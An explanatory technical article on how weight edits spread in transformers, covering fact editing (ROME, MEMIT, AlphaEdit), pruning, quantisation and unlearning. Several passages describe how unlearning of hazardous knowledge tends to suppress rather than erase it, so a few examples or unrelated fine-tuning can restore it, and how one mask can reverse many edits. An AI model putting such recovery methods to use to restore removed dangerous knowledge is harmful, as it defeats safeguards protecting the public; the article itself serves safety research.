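# Locality and propagation of edits in transformer networks

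## What a local change to a transformer is

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost every large language model. Training adjusts its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that store what the model has learned. After training, people often want to edit these weights, perhaps to correct a fact or to remove knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. The locality of an edit is the degree to which it does only what its makers intended. Its propagation is the spread of its effects to the model's other knowledge and abilities. Some of this spread is damage, but some is welcome. For example, a model edited to name a country's new president should also change its answer about who lives in the presidential palace.

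### The residual stream

A language model takes in text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how likely it is to come next. Each position in the row carries a vector, a list of $d$ numbers, with $d$ in the hundreds for small models and in the tens of thousands for large ones. The vector starts out as a fixed entry for the token at that position. Each layer then computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into the inner workings of neural networks, write its value after layer $\ell$ as

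$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\big(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\big)$$

Here $h_0$ is the starting vector, $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ are what the two halves of layer $k$ add, and $h'_k$ is the stream after the first half's output has been added. The formula leaves out a step that rescales the stream before each half uses it. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into the scores for the next token.

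The first half of a layer consists of attention heads, which move information from one position to another. A head multiplies the stream by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value for each position. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the others, converts the matches into proportions that add up to one, and adds the values, mixed in those proportions, to the stream. In "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a head at the last word can fetch what earlier layers have computed about the tower. In models that write from left to right, heads cannot use information from later positions.

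The second half is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position separately:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

Multiplying by $W_1$ gives a longer vector, typically four times the length of the stream, whose entries are the hidden neurons. The function $\sigma$ sets how strongly each neuron fires (a common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero), and $W_2$ turns the result back into a vector of length $d$. Each neuron therefore has one fixed vector, its column of $W_2$, and adds that vector to the stream in proportion to how strongly it fires. Many researchers regard the MLP as a store of keys and values, in which a pattern in the stream retrieves a stored vector, and much of the work on editing facts targets $W_2$.

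Now suppose that somebody edits the MLP of layer $k$ so that it adds a slightly different vector, and call the difference $\delta$. The sum carries $\delta$ forward. What one layer has added stays in the stream, as Elhage and colleagues point out, until some later layer cancels it by adding the negative. That is only the direct part of the effect. Every head and MLP after layer $k$ now works from an altered input, so its own addition changes too:

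$$\Delta h_\ell = \delta + \sum_{j=k+1}^{\ell} \Delta_j$$

where $\Delta_j$ is the change in what layer $j$ adds, and depends on $\delta$ and on all the changes in between. In a 50-layer model an edit to layer 5 passes through 45 more layers, while an edit to layer 50 goes straight to the final scores. The neurons can also magnify a change, since one that was just below its threshold may switch on. And attention carries the change sideways, from the token where it began to every later token in the text.

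An edit can reach a layer without changing what the layer computes. A single head often uses only 64 or 128 dimensions of the stream, and if $\delta$ has no component along those directions, the head does what it did before. Elhage and colleagues measure the coupling between two layers with "virtual weights", the product of the matrix with which the earlier layer writes and the matrix with which the later one reads. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that the components of a transformer can affect one another only through the stream. The architecture therefore has no barrier that confines an edit, and an early edit stays contained only if later layers don't use the directions it changed or happen to cancel it.

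Unused directions in the residual stream are probably scarce. If each MLP has four neurons per stream dimension, then by the halfway point of a 50-layer model, 100 neurons per dimension have written to the stream, and another 100 per dimension read from it in the later layers.

### Features and superposition

On the usual view, the layers read and write features. A feature is a direction in the network's activations that represents something, such as a topic or a property of a word. The further the activation vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. The survey by Barez and colleagues calls a direction a feature only if it correlates with the thing it represents and pushing the activations along it changes how the model handles that thing.

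A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to each other. Superposition means storing more than $d$ features, so some of their directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) studies very small networks trained to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover it. One arrangement it describes puts six features into three dimensions, at the corners of an octahedron. One feature points east and another west, one north and one south, one up and one down. East and north are at right angles, so the amount of one doesn't affect the reading of the other. East and west are opposites, so when only east is active, the reading of west is negative, and a ReLU sets it to zero, which correctly marks west as inactive. If both are active at once, they cancel and the network loses both. The scheme works well only when features are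 sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time, because opposite features are then rarely active together.

In the same picture, an edit that adds a vector pointing east strengthens the east feature, weakens the west feature by the same amount, and leaves the other four unchanged. The weakening of the west feature is interference, meaning a change in one stored item because it shares directions or weights with another. The toy networks tended to place features that occur together at right angles, and features that never occur together opposite each other. If large models do something similar, the features most exposed to an edit could be ones that have little to do with its target, which people would be unlikely to test.

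The number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension of a space, so a network with thousands of dimensions can hold very many features with only slight overlap between any two. Whether large language models do this is in dispute. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis, and Cammarata, in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that it was the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons in an old image classifier that first suggested it. The geometry of the octahedron holds either way, and any two items with overlapping directions will interfere, however many such pairs there are.

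### Four kinds of change

Rewriting a fact means changing one association, such as the link between "Rome", "is located in" and "Italy", and nothing else. The best-known method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), adds a correction to $W_2$ in one MLP layer, so that the pattern of neurons the subject activates now produces a vector that leads to the new answer. The correction is a single column multiplied by a single row, hence "rank one". In GPT2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion weights on which researchers still test many edits, $W_2$ in one layer holds about ten million numbers, less than one per cent of the total.

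Pruning removes weights, neurons, heads or whole layers, either to shrink the model or to get rid of a behaviour. It requires a score for choosing what to remove. The obvious choice is to remove the smallest weights first, but size can mislead. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 note from Anthropic, rewrote a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights as some 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. Deleting the 70 per cent of connections with the least effect on the output raised the model's error by only 0.01 nats (a nat is about 1.4 bits of information), and deleting 85 per cent raised it by 0.1. Yet there were helpful and harmful connections at every size. The largest direct connection from the token "IN" promoted the ending "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. These connections are products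 of several matrices, not weights that anyone would prune in practice, so the percentages don't carry over to ordinary pruning, though the warning about size probably does.

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to one of a few allowed values. Going from 16 bits to 4 leaves 16 allowed values. If these lie a step $s$ apart, rounding moves each weight within their range by at most $s/2$, so nearly every weight in the network shifts a little. The purpose is to save memory and time, ideally without changing the network's behaviour.

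Unlearning further trains a trained model to remove chosen knowledge or abilities. It uses a forget set $D_f$, which contains the data to remove, and usually a retain set $D_r$, which contains data on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. Adjacent knowledge is close in subject to the forget set but should be kept. For example, if the forget set is about making viruses more dangerous, ordinary virology is adjacent knowledge, and a retain set of general encyclopaedia articles may do little to protect it.

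The simplest objective reverses ordinary training. Writing $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives to text $y$ after $x$, gradient ascent with a retain term minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The first part lowers the probability of the forget set, the second is normal training on the retain set, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025) explains that the reversed gradient on its own also disrupts unrelated knowledge. This is partly because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so the optimiser can always improve the objective by lowering the probability further, long after the model has stopped producing the text.

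Negative preference optimisation (NPO) puts a floor under the first part. With $r = p_\theta(y\mid x)/p_0(y\mid x)$, the ratio of the current probability to that under the original model, it minimises

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log(1 + r^{\beta})\big]$$

usually with the same retain term. This can't go below zero. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, a factor that equals 1 at the start and shrinks as the model forgets. With $\beta = 1$, a text whose probability has dropped to a tenth gets a push less than a fifth as strong as at the beginning.

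Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) leaves the output probabilities alone and goes for the residual stream. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\,\lVert h_\ell(x) - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\,\lVert h_\ell(x) - h^{0}_\ell(x)\rVert^2$$

where $u$ is a fixed random direction, $c$ sets its length, $\alpha$ sets the balance and $h^{0}_\ell$ is the stream in the original model. On hazardous text the stream at layer $\ell$ (the eighth, in one well-known version) turns into noise; on retain text it stays where it was. RMU puts propagation to use. It spoils the stream at one point and leaves the later layers to fail by themselves.

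### Three claims about locality

The literature uses "locality" for two properties, and an edit can have either without the other. *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for trying out edits, uses "locality" to mean that an edit stays within a small subset of the parameters, and "specificity" to mean that only the target fact changes. Barez and colleagues, writing on unlearning, use "locality" to mean that the model's harmless abilities survive.

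Parameter locality is the claim that a change touches only a small share of the weights. Behavioural locality is the claim that only the intended outputs change. Localisation is the claim that a piece of knowledge or a skill in the unedited model depends on an identifiable small part of the network. Researchers usually support it by ablation, which means setting that part to zero or to a neutral value and seeing what the model loses. Even if a fact depends on a few weights, those may not be the right ones to edit, and an edit confined to a few weights can still change other outputs.

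At the extreme, setting a single weight to zero can leave some large models unable to write a sensible sentence. In a less extreme case, Benz and colleagues used ROME on GPT2-XL to insert the false statement that China is on the continent of Antarctica. The edit changed one matrix, and the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose to 50 times its previous value. The formula for a ROME edit divides by a number that depends on how the model represents the subject. For this edit, that number and the size of the resulting update were both three orders of magnitude outside their normal range. Two other false edits, one placing Sri Lanka to the south of Australia and one making Paris the capital of Germany, did no such harm. The China edit differed from them in having a one-token subject at the very start of the prompt, which is consistent with earlier work on such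 collapses. All three edits changed the same share of the weights, so that share can't explain the difference in outcome.

Conversely, a change to nearly all the weights can have narrow effects. The task vector method, for example, trains a copy of the model on the forget set, so that the copy becomes better at the unwanted behaviour, and then subtracts the original weights from the copy's weights. Subtracting this difference, the task vector, from the original model moves each weight in the opposite direction to the one training moved it. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which the resulting model lost the material in the forget set and kept its other abilities, though they add that the method is sensitive to its settings. As with every claim of behavioural locality, this result covers only the abilities that the experimenters tested.

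Localisation can hold while behavioural locality fails, because the part in question may have other work. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give a neat case from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. One neuron in layer 28 adds the token "John" when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. It also adds "John" when the prompt asks for the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who wanted to strip the model of hacking knowledge might well come across this neuron and silence it, and the Bible answer would lose some of its support too. (Only some, in all likelihood. Shone and Dunlap find that it usually takes changes to many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong.)

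Skills can share parts in the same way. In two-layer transformers without MLPs, Elhage and colleagues traced in-context learning, the use of patterns in the prompt to predict what comes next, to a few attention heads that they call induction heads. Ablating those heads might stop such a model from continuing one particular kind of sequence, but it would also take away the ability to continue all the others. If an ablation removes the target skill, that skill depends on the ablated part, but one has to run other tests to learn whether anything else does.

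### Suppression and erasure

Suppose a model no longer answers questions about some toxin. The knowledge may be gone from the weights (erasure), or it may still be there but something new keeps it from reaching the output (suppression). Testing the model only with those questions gives the same result in both cases.

Much of the evidence suggests that unlearning suppresses knowledge. Barez and colleagues judge that methods based on fine-tuning (further training on a small set of texts) or simple adjustments to the weights tend to mask abilities and leave the machinery behind them largely intact. They base this on how readily the lost knowledge returns. A few examples of the removed material can bring it back, and in some studies a small amount of harmless, unrelated text was enough. The result with unrelated text is stronger evidence, because training on texts about a removed topic, such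 as a toxin, might teach the model the facts again. Unrelated text can't teach those facts, so any that return must still have been in the weights.

Barez and colleagues cite an analysis that attributes much of RMU's effect to noise that the altered model adds to the residual stream whenever it detects hazardous content, rather than to any removal of knowledge. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models that other groups had trained to forget material on cyberattacks, and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge. They compare the mechanism to a backdoor, a hidden response that a certain kind of input triggers.

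Rewriting a fact raises the same question. Benz and colleagues asked GPT2-XL where Elon Musk was born and tracked the leading candidates for the next token at each layer. In the original model, the first sign of South Africa appeared at layer 39. They then used ROME at layer 17 to change the answer to "Germany", which was already the top candidate at layer 24. They argue that if the edit had replaced the old fact where it was stored, the new answer should have emerged at about the same depth as the old one. The edit looks more like an added shortcut. One example can't settle that, and it doesn't show that the old association survived.

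How much the difference between suppression and erasure matters depends on what access people will have to the model. If users can only send it questions, suppression may be enough, provided that it withstands determined attempts to get round it. If the developer publishes the weights or lets customers fine-tune the model, anyone with a little data can try to undo the suppression. Erasure would be safer there, but it is likely to cause more collateral damage, meaning the loss of knowledge or skill that the change was not meant to affect. Erasure has to change the weights that hold the knowledge, and some of those, like the "John" neuron's, may serve other purposes. Suppression can leave shared neurons unchanged and block the result later in the network.

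Even completely erasing a piece of knowledge might not remove an ability. Barez and colleagues warn that a model with no trace left of one synthesis route could work it out again from the ordinary chemistry it kept. Preventing this would mean also removing some of that chemistry, which the retain set was meant to protect.

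## Why rewriting one fact disturbs others

Editing one fact can disturb others because they all pass through the same matrix, $W_2$. If an MLP is a store of keys and values, the key is the vector of hidden-neuron activations, $k = \sigma(W_1h + b_1)$, and the value is $v = W_2k$ (the derivations leave out the constant $b_2$). For "Eiffel Tower", the value should contain something that later layers can turn into "Paris". Every fact whose key includes a given neuron uses that neuron's column of $W_2$, so changing the column to edit the tower's location can also change the values for other facts.

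### The rank-one edit

ROME, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, chooses a layer by causal tracing, which finds the activations an answer depends on. It takes the key $k_e$ at the last token of the subject and searches for a value $v_e$ that makes the model give the new answer. It then needs a matrix that maps $k_e$ to $v_e$ and changes as little else as possible.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, spell out the algebra. Let the columns of $K$ be the keys of everything the layer already stores, let the columns of $V$ be the matching values, and write $W$ for $W_2$. Assume that training has left $W$ as the matrix with the smallest squared error $\lVert WK - V\rVert^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $WKK^T = VK^T$. The edited matrix $\hat W$ should minimise the same error, but subject to $\hat Wk_e = v_e$. The constraint adds one term, with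 an unknown vector $\Lambda$:

$$\hat W KK^T = VK^T + \Lambda k_e^T$$

Subtracting the equation for $W$ and writing $C = KK^T$ leaves

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_e)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_e - Wk_e}{k_e^TC^{-1}k_e}$$

where the value of $\Lambda$ follows from the constraint. $C$ is a table of how strongly each pair of neurons fires together across the stored keys. Its inverse turns the update away from the patterns that those keys use most.

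To see what the edit does to some other fact, multiply the new matrix by that fact's key $k_j$:

$$\hat Wk_j = Wk_j + p(k_e,k_j)\,\delta, \qquad p(k_i,k_j) = \frac{k_i^TC^{-1}k_j}{k_i^TC^{-1}k_i}$$

Here $\delta = v_e - Wk_e$ is the shift in the edited fact's value, and $p$ is the share of $\delta$ that reaches the other fact. For the edited key itself, $p = 1$. If $p$ is zero, the edit does not interfere with the other fact, and if $p$ is negative, the other fact's value moves in the opposite direction.

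Suppose that a layer has only two neurons and stores two facts, with keys $k_1 = (2,1)$ and $k_2 = (2,-1)$. (Negative activations are normal in the gated MLPs of most current models.) The keys have a cosine similarity of 0.6, so an edit to one fact that ignored $C$ would shift the other by 60 per cent as much. Here $C$ is $\mathrm{diag}(8,2)$, so $k_1^TC^{-1}k_2 = 4/8 - 1/2 = 0$, and ROME can rewrite $k_1$'s fact and leave the other unchanged. The same is true of any two keys stored in two dimensions, unless one is a multiple of the other.

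Now add a third fact with key $k_3 = (0,1)$, which makes $C = \mathrm{diag}(8,3)$. Editing $k_1$ gives

$$p(k_1,k_2) = \frac{4/8 - 1/3}{4/8 + 1/3} = 0.2, \qquad p(k_1,k_3) = \frac{1/3}{4/8 + 1/3} = 0.4$$

so 20 per cent of the shift reaches $k_2$ and 40 per cent reaches $k_3$. No choice of matrix could avoid this. Since $k_3$ is half the difference between $k_1$ and $k_2$, its value is always half the difference between their values, and if one of the three moves, at least one of the others must move too. One could spare $k_2$ and move $k_3$ by 50 per cent, or spare $k_3$ and move $k_2$ by the full 100. ROME's compromise has the smallest total squared error.

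Interference also depends on which fact one edits. An edit to $k_3$ passes its entire shift to $k_1$ and the opposite shift to $k_2$. In general, the squares of the shares that reach the other stored keys add up to $1/h - 1$, where $h = k_e^TC^{-1}k_e$. For a stored key, $h$ lies between 0 and 1; it is 5/6 for $k_1$ and 1/3 for $k_3$. If the stored keys span the whole space, their values of $h$ add up to the number of neurons, so storing more keys in a layer lowers the average $h$ and raises the interference. If a layer of GPT2-XL, which has 6,400 hidden neurons, stored 100,000 keys with equal $h$, an edit to one would typically pass about 1.2 per cent of its shift to each of the others.

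ROME divides by $h$, which was far outside its normal range when Benz and colleagues edited a model to place China in Antarctica. In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli trace collapses after a single edit to irregularities in ROME's code. With their corrected version, they saw no collapse, even in long runs of edits. Such sudden failures are therefore separate from the interference in the derivation, which remains when the code is correct.

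### How much keys overlap in real models

Hu and colleagues computed the key overlap $p$ for every pair among 128 facts in 11 models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families, and found overlapping keys in every layer of every model. Most values of $p$ were close to zero and their average was zero, but a few were very large. In the first layer of four models, the overlap between the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky was above 0.95, and in GPT-J it reached 1.00. An edit there that made French the native language of one would do the same for the other. "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" also had an overlap of 1.00 in GPT-J.

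Hu and colleagues take such pairs to be closely related pieces of knowledge, but the most extreme overlaps may have more to do with spelling than with Russian writers or operating systems. The two surnames end in the same letters and the two software names in the same digit, and in the first layer the vector at the last token still mostly reflects that token. If spelling is the explanation, these overlaps should matter less in the middle layers, where people usually apply ROME.

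Within each family, larger models had more sharply peaked distributions of $p$, with more of the pairs close to zero. The distributions were also more sharply peaked in early layers than in late ones. Hu and colleagues conclude that models with more capacity store facts further apart. Their measure, kurtosis, describes a distribution's shape and not its width, so it can't show by itself that average interference falls. Their plots for three GPT-2 models and GPT-J are better evidence, because the distributions narrow around zero as the models grow. The largest model they tested had 13 billion weights, so we don't know whether the trend continues to today's largest models.

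The separation appears only after one rescales the keys by $C^{-1/2}$, a step known as whitening. In two Llama 3 models, the angles between whitened keys clustered around 90 degrees, while those between raw keys did not. Whitening itself must account for some of this, since it makes even $(2,1)$ and $(2,-1)$ perpendicular. In practice, the similarity of two raw keys is a poor guide to whether an edit to one will disturb the other.

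### Thousands of edits

Each further edit adds its own interference. After $n$ edits, the value of an unedited fact $j$ has moved by

$$\Delta_j = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(k_{e_i},k_j)\,\delta_i$$

For an edited fact, the sum includes only later edits, so the earliest edits are disturbed most. ROME makes this worse because it computes $C$ only once, from the original keys, so its formula doesn't protect the facts that earlier edits inserted.

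Hu and colleagues report that ROME and MEMIT, its successor for editing many facts at once, can make a model unusable after dozens or hundreds of edits, and argue that the interference grows linearly without limit. Whether it grows linearly depends on the directions of the shifts. Suppose each edit shifts its target by a fixed length and an unrelated fact by 1 per cent of that length. After 2,500 edits, the small shifts add up to about half of one full shift if their directions are independent, because they largely cancel, but to 25 full shifts if their directions all agree. Since $p$ averages zero, one might expect much of the interference to cancel, unless different edits have something in common.

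The shifts can also vary in length. *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Sequential Model Editing* (2026) found that, during a long run of edits, the size of the edited matrix relative to the original exploded as editing success collapsed. In the formula, each $\delta_i$ is the gap between the desired value and what the current matrix produces, so a distorted matrix may need larger corrections, which distort it further.

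There is also evidence that some directions in the matrix matter far more than others. Any matrix stretches its inputs more along some directions than along others. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) found that repeated edits gradually disrupt the directions with the strongest stretch, and that this disruption is closely associated with the loss of both editing success and general ability. The paper proposes a filter, REVIVE, that removes the part of each update that would disturb those directions, without needing a list of the facts that depend on them. In tests of up to 20,000 edits, models with the filter kept much more of their general ability.

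### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

MEMIT, also by Meng and colleagues, spreads the change over several layers. If $K_1$ holds the new keys, $V_1$ their desired values and $K_0$ the keys to preserve, its update to one layer is

$$\Delta = (V_1 - WK_1)\,K_1^T\,(K_0K_0^T + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}$$

MEMIT's formula balances the error on the new facts against the error on the old ones, so the new facts no longer have to come out exactly right. For a single fact with $K_0K_0^T = C$, the update is ROME's multiplied by $h/(1+h)$. In the three-key example, 45 per cent of the desired shift would arrive at $k_1$, 9 per cent at $k_2$ and 18 per cent at $k_3$, so the target gets less but the proportions are the same. MEMIT's advantage therefore has to come from spreading the update across layers and from solving for many facts together, which accounts for overlaps among the new keys.

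Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEdit*, replace this balance with a prohibition. Their method computes a projection matrix $P$ that removes from an update every component that could act on the preserved keys. The directions that remain make up the null space. For any update $\Delta$,

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

so every preserved key still retrieves exactly the same value. An extra term in the objective discourages changes to the facts from earlier edits.

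The three-key example shows that fully protecting the keys in $K_0$ can prevent an edit or increase the damage to other keys. If $K_0$ contains both $k_2$ and $k_3$, no direction is left and $k_1$ can't be edited. If $K_0$ contains only $k_2$, an edit along $(1,2)$ is possible, but it moves $k_3$ by 50 per cent of the shift, more than the 40 per cent under ROME.

Nobody can list all of a real model's keys, so Fang and colleagues estimate $K_0$ from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia. The sampled keys leave hardly any direction entirely unused, so the method counts a direction as free if its eigenvalue in $K_0K_0^T$, a measure of how much the keys use it, is no more than 0.01. The guarantee is therefore approximate even within the edited layer.

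The protection is weaker still beyond that layer. If every token in a prompt had a protected key, the edit would not change the layer's output or anything after it. But a prompt may mention the edited subject and then ask about a protected one. The protected subject's key still retrieves its old value, but the edited subject's position now carries a shifted value, and attention heads in later layers can carry that shift to later positions. The later MLPs then receive keys that the projection did not account for. Editing several layers adds to the problem, because an edit in one layer can alter the keys that reach the next.

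After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit did far better than the older methods but still disturbed other facts. Fang and colleagues used CounterFact, a collection of false facts for testing edits. The edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the original in 99 per cent of cases with AlphaEdit, against 66 per cent with MEMIT. For neighbouring facts, the model favoured the right answer in 89 per cent of cases before any edits, 68 per cent after AlphaEdit and 52 per cent after MEMIT. Each test compares two answers, so MEMIT's score on neighbouring facts is about what guessing would achieve.

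An edited model can also revert to the old fact. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) edited Llama 3 8B to name a new US president, but it gave the old answer when they put the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" before the prompt. When they used a Wikipedia summary of the old answer instead, models edited with AlphaEdit reverted in 73 per cent of cases, although all of these edits had worked on the plain prompt. The cause was largely attention heads in later layers, which bring in information about the original answer. Xie and colleagues chose test cases that were vulnerable to such prompts, so the rate for ordinary edits is probably lower.

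AlphaEdit's protection may also fail over longer runs of edits. *The Labyrinth and the Thread* (2026), a conference presentation, reports that null-space projection can fail, and that a different constraint kept results stable over 10,000 edits. Without that constraint, perplexity rose above 300,000 and scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, fell to zero. The presentation also finds that all the editing methods it compares are competitive when the constraint is applied.

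How quickly interference builds up over repeated edits depends a great deal on the editing method. A model starts with the same overlapping keys whichever method one uses, yet some methods ruin it within a few hundred edits and others keep it working for thousands. The overlap makes some interference unavoidable, but this difference between methods makes it hard to accept the claim by Hu and colleagues that superposition is *the* fundamental reason repeated editing fails.

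### Facts about the same subject

No such projection can protect other facts about the same subject. A model that reads from left to right processes "The Eiffel Tower" before it reads whether the prompt is about the tower's city or its architect. Every prompt that begins with that subject therefore produces the same key at the end of the subject and receives the full shift. Only later computation, which also has access to the relation, can keep the architect from changing along with the city.

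In a controlled study, ROME edits damaged other facts about the same subject far more than facts that shared only the relation. For *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on artificial facts about 200 entities and 50 relations. Each fact was written as three tokens, one each for the subject, relation and object. The models learned about 99 per cent of the facts, so the researchers could be fairly sure what was stored before each edit. At least 99 per cent of the facts that shared the edited fact's relation but not its subject survived. Of those that shared its subject, between 17 and 57 per cent survived, depending on the model, and the deepest model did worst in both sets of artificial facts.

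Takahashi and colleagues also measured how strongly the change to the matrix acted on facts with the same subject as the edited fact and on facts with the same relation. In one 6-layer model, the effect was five times as large for same-subject facts. But in the 24-layer model with the worst losses, the effect averaged 5.9 for same-subject facts and 4.7 for same-relation facts, even though 17 per cent of the same-subject facts survived and 99.8 per cent of the same-relation facts did. So the size of the disturbance in the edited layer can't fully explain which facts survive. The later layers must absorb some disturbances and magnify others.

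In the set of facts that had a few highly connected entities, as real knowledge does, edits to those entities did the most damage. This may be partly because those entities appear in more facts, so there are more facts for an edit to damage.

The coefficient $p$ measures how far the other facts' values move if their keys stay fixed. An edit can also move the internal representations of other entities, which changes the keys that later layers receive. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch on a structured set of linked facts and tracked its representations as they edited it. Before editing, the entities formed an orderly geometric arrangement that the model used to infer facts it hadn't seen. The edits distorted this arrangement for entities well beyond the target, an effect the paper calls representation shattering.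 The model lost more accuracy when the shattering was more severe. Nishi and colleagues found the same effect in pre-trained Llama models and in Mamba, which is not a transformer. Shattering could explain why edits sometimes harm reasoning as well as recall, since distorting the arrangement would also disrupt inferences that depend on it.

### One mask for many edits

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found in *One Mask to Rule Them All* that a single repair undoes most edits made to a model with the same method, which suggests that the edits change the matrix in partly the same way. They made thousands of edits with ROME and MEMIT to GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each combination of method and model, they used one mask, a pattern of zeros and ones that deletes chosen entries of the edited matrix. They trained each mask to make the model prefer the original answer again while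 deleting few weights and otherwise keeping the model's outputs close to those of the unedited model.

The masks reversed over 80 per cent of the edits they were trained on and, according to the paper's summary, over 70 per cent of edits not used in training. (The test results ranged from 68 per cent, for ROME on Qwen2.5, to 82 per cent.) The masks deleted between 4.5 and 15 per cent of the weights in one edited layer. In GPT-2 XL, the ROME mask also partly reversed the side effects of editing, lowering perplexity from 44.5 to 25.7, compared with 17.8 before the edits.

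A mask contains no facts, so the old answers must still have been somewhere in the model. This is strong evidence that ROME and MEMIT often suppress a fact without erasing it. The evidence isn't quite conclusive, because the test edits came from the same ten relations as the training edits. If a relation has only a few common answers, a mask could score well by restoring those.

Holmov and colleagues also looked at how the suppression works. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit made the edited layer's contribution to the answer 35 times as large as normal. Attention heads in later layers then contributed much more to the new answer, while the later MLPs behaved much as before. The mask removed this increase in the attention heads' contribution. This fits the shortcut that Benz and colleagues saw in GPT-2 XL, and may help explain why an edited fact often fails to carry over to facts that follow from it.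 When Holmov and colleagues applied the mask *during* editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98 to 38 per cent. They conclude that the shared mechanism is necessary for an edit to succeed, which may be true of most edits, but more than a third still worked without it.

The result is also relevant to how interference accumulates. One mask can undo unrelated edits only if those edits depend on many of the same positions in the matrix. This suggests that their updates share a component. If they do, the unwanted shifts would tend to add up instead of cancelling. Holmov and colleagues didn't test this, but it would help explain why repeated editing with ROME fails so soon even though most values of $p$ are tiny.

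### If every neuron had one job

The interference argument seems to rest on superposition, which is disputed. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function. Another 7 per cent or so have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Cammarata warns that the numbers depend on how weak an activation one considers and on what counts as one thing. For instance, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to steam engines and sea voyages in general.

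Other recent work supports this. Shone and Dunlap sampled cases across several inputs and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of them or fewer. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that deleting the weakest 92 per cent of activations among the expert neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. It also reports that most neurons have a single dominant role, though some have several unrelated ones. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as the features of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to untangle superposition.

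Keys could still interfere if every neuron had a single purpose, because a key is a pattern over many neurons and two patterns can share a neuron. Imagine a layer with three single-purpose neurons, which stand for "in France", "in Italy" and "capital city". Paris has the key $(1,0,1)$, Rome $(0,1,1)$, Lyon $(1,0,0)$ and Milan $(0,1,0)$. By the formula for $p$, an edit to Paris passes a third of its shift to Rome, a third to Lyon and minus a third to Milan. The four keys can't all be linearly independent because they lie in a three-dimensional space.

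The converse also fails. With only the keys $(2,1)$ and $(2,-1)$, both neurons fire for both facts, yet an edit to one fact leaves the other unchanged. Whether an edit disturbs other facts depends on how many keys share the space and how they are arranged, not on whether a person can name what a neuron does. Hu and colleagues use "superposition" to mean that $p$ isn't zero, and they could be right about that even if Cammarata is right about neurons.

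Evidence suggests that facts share neurons, so their keys can interfere with one another. Shone and Dunlap found that the many neurons behind a typical fact mostly represent related concepts. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 38 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. If two tokens each drew a fifth of a layer's neurons at random, each would share about a fifth of its set with the other. The falling share is consistent with Hu and colleagues' finding that facts are further apart in larger models.

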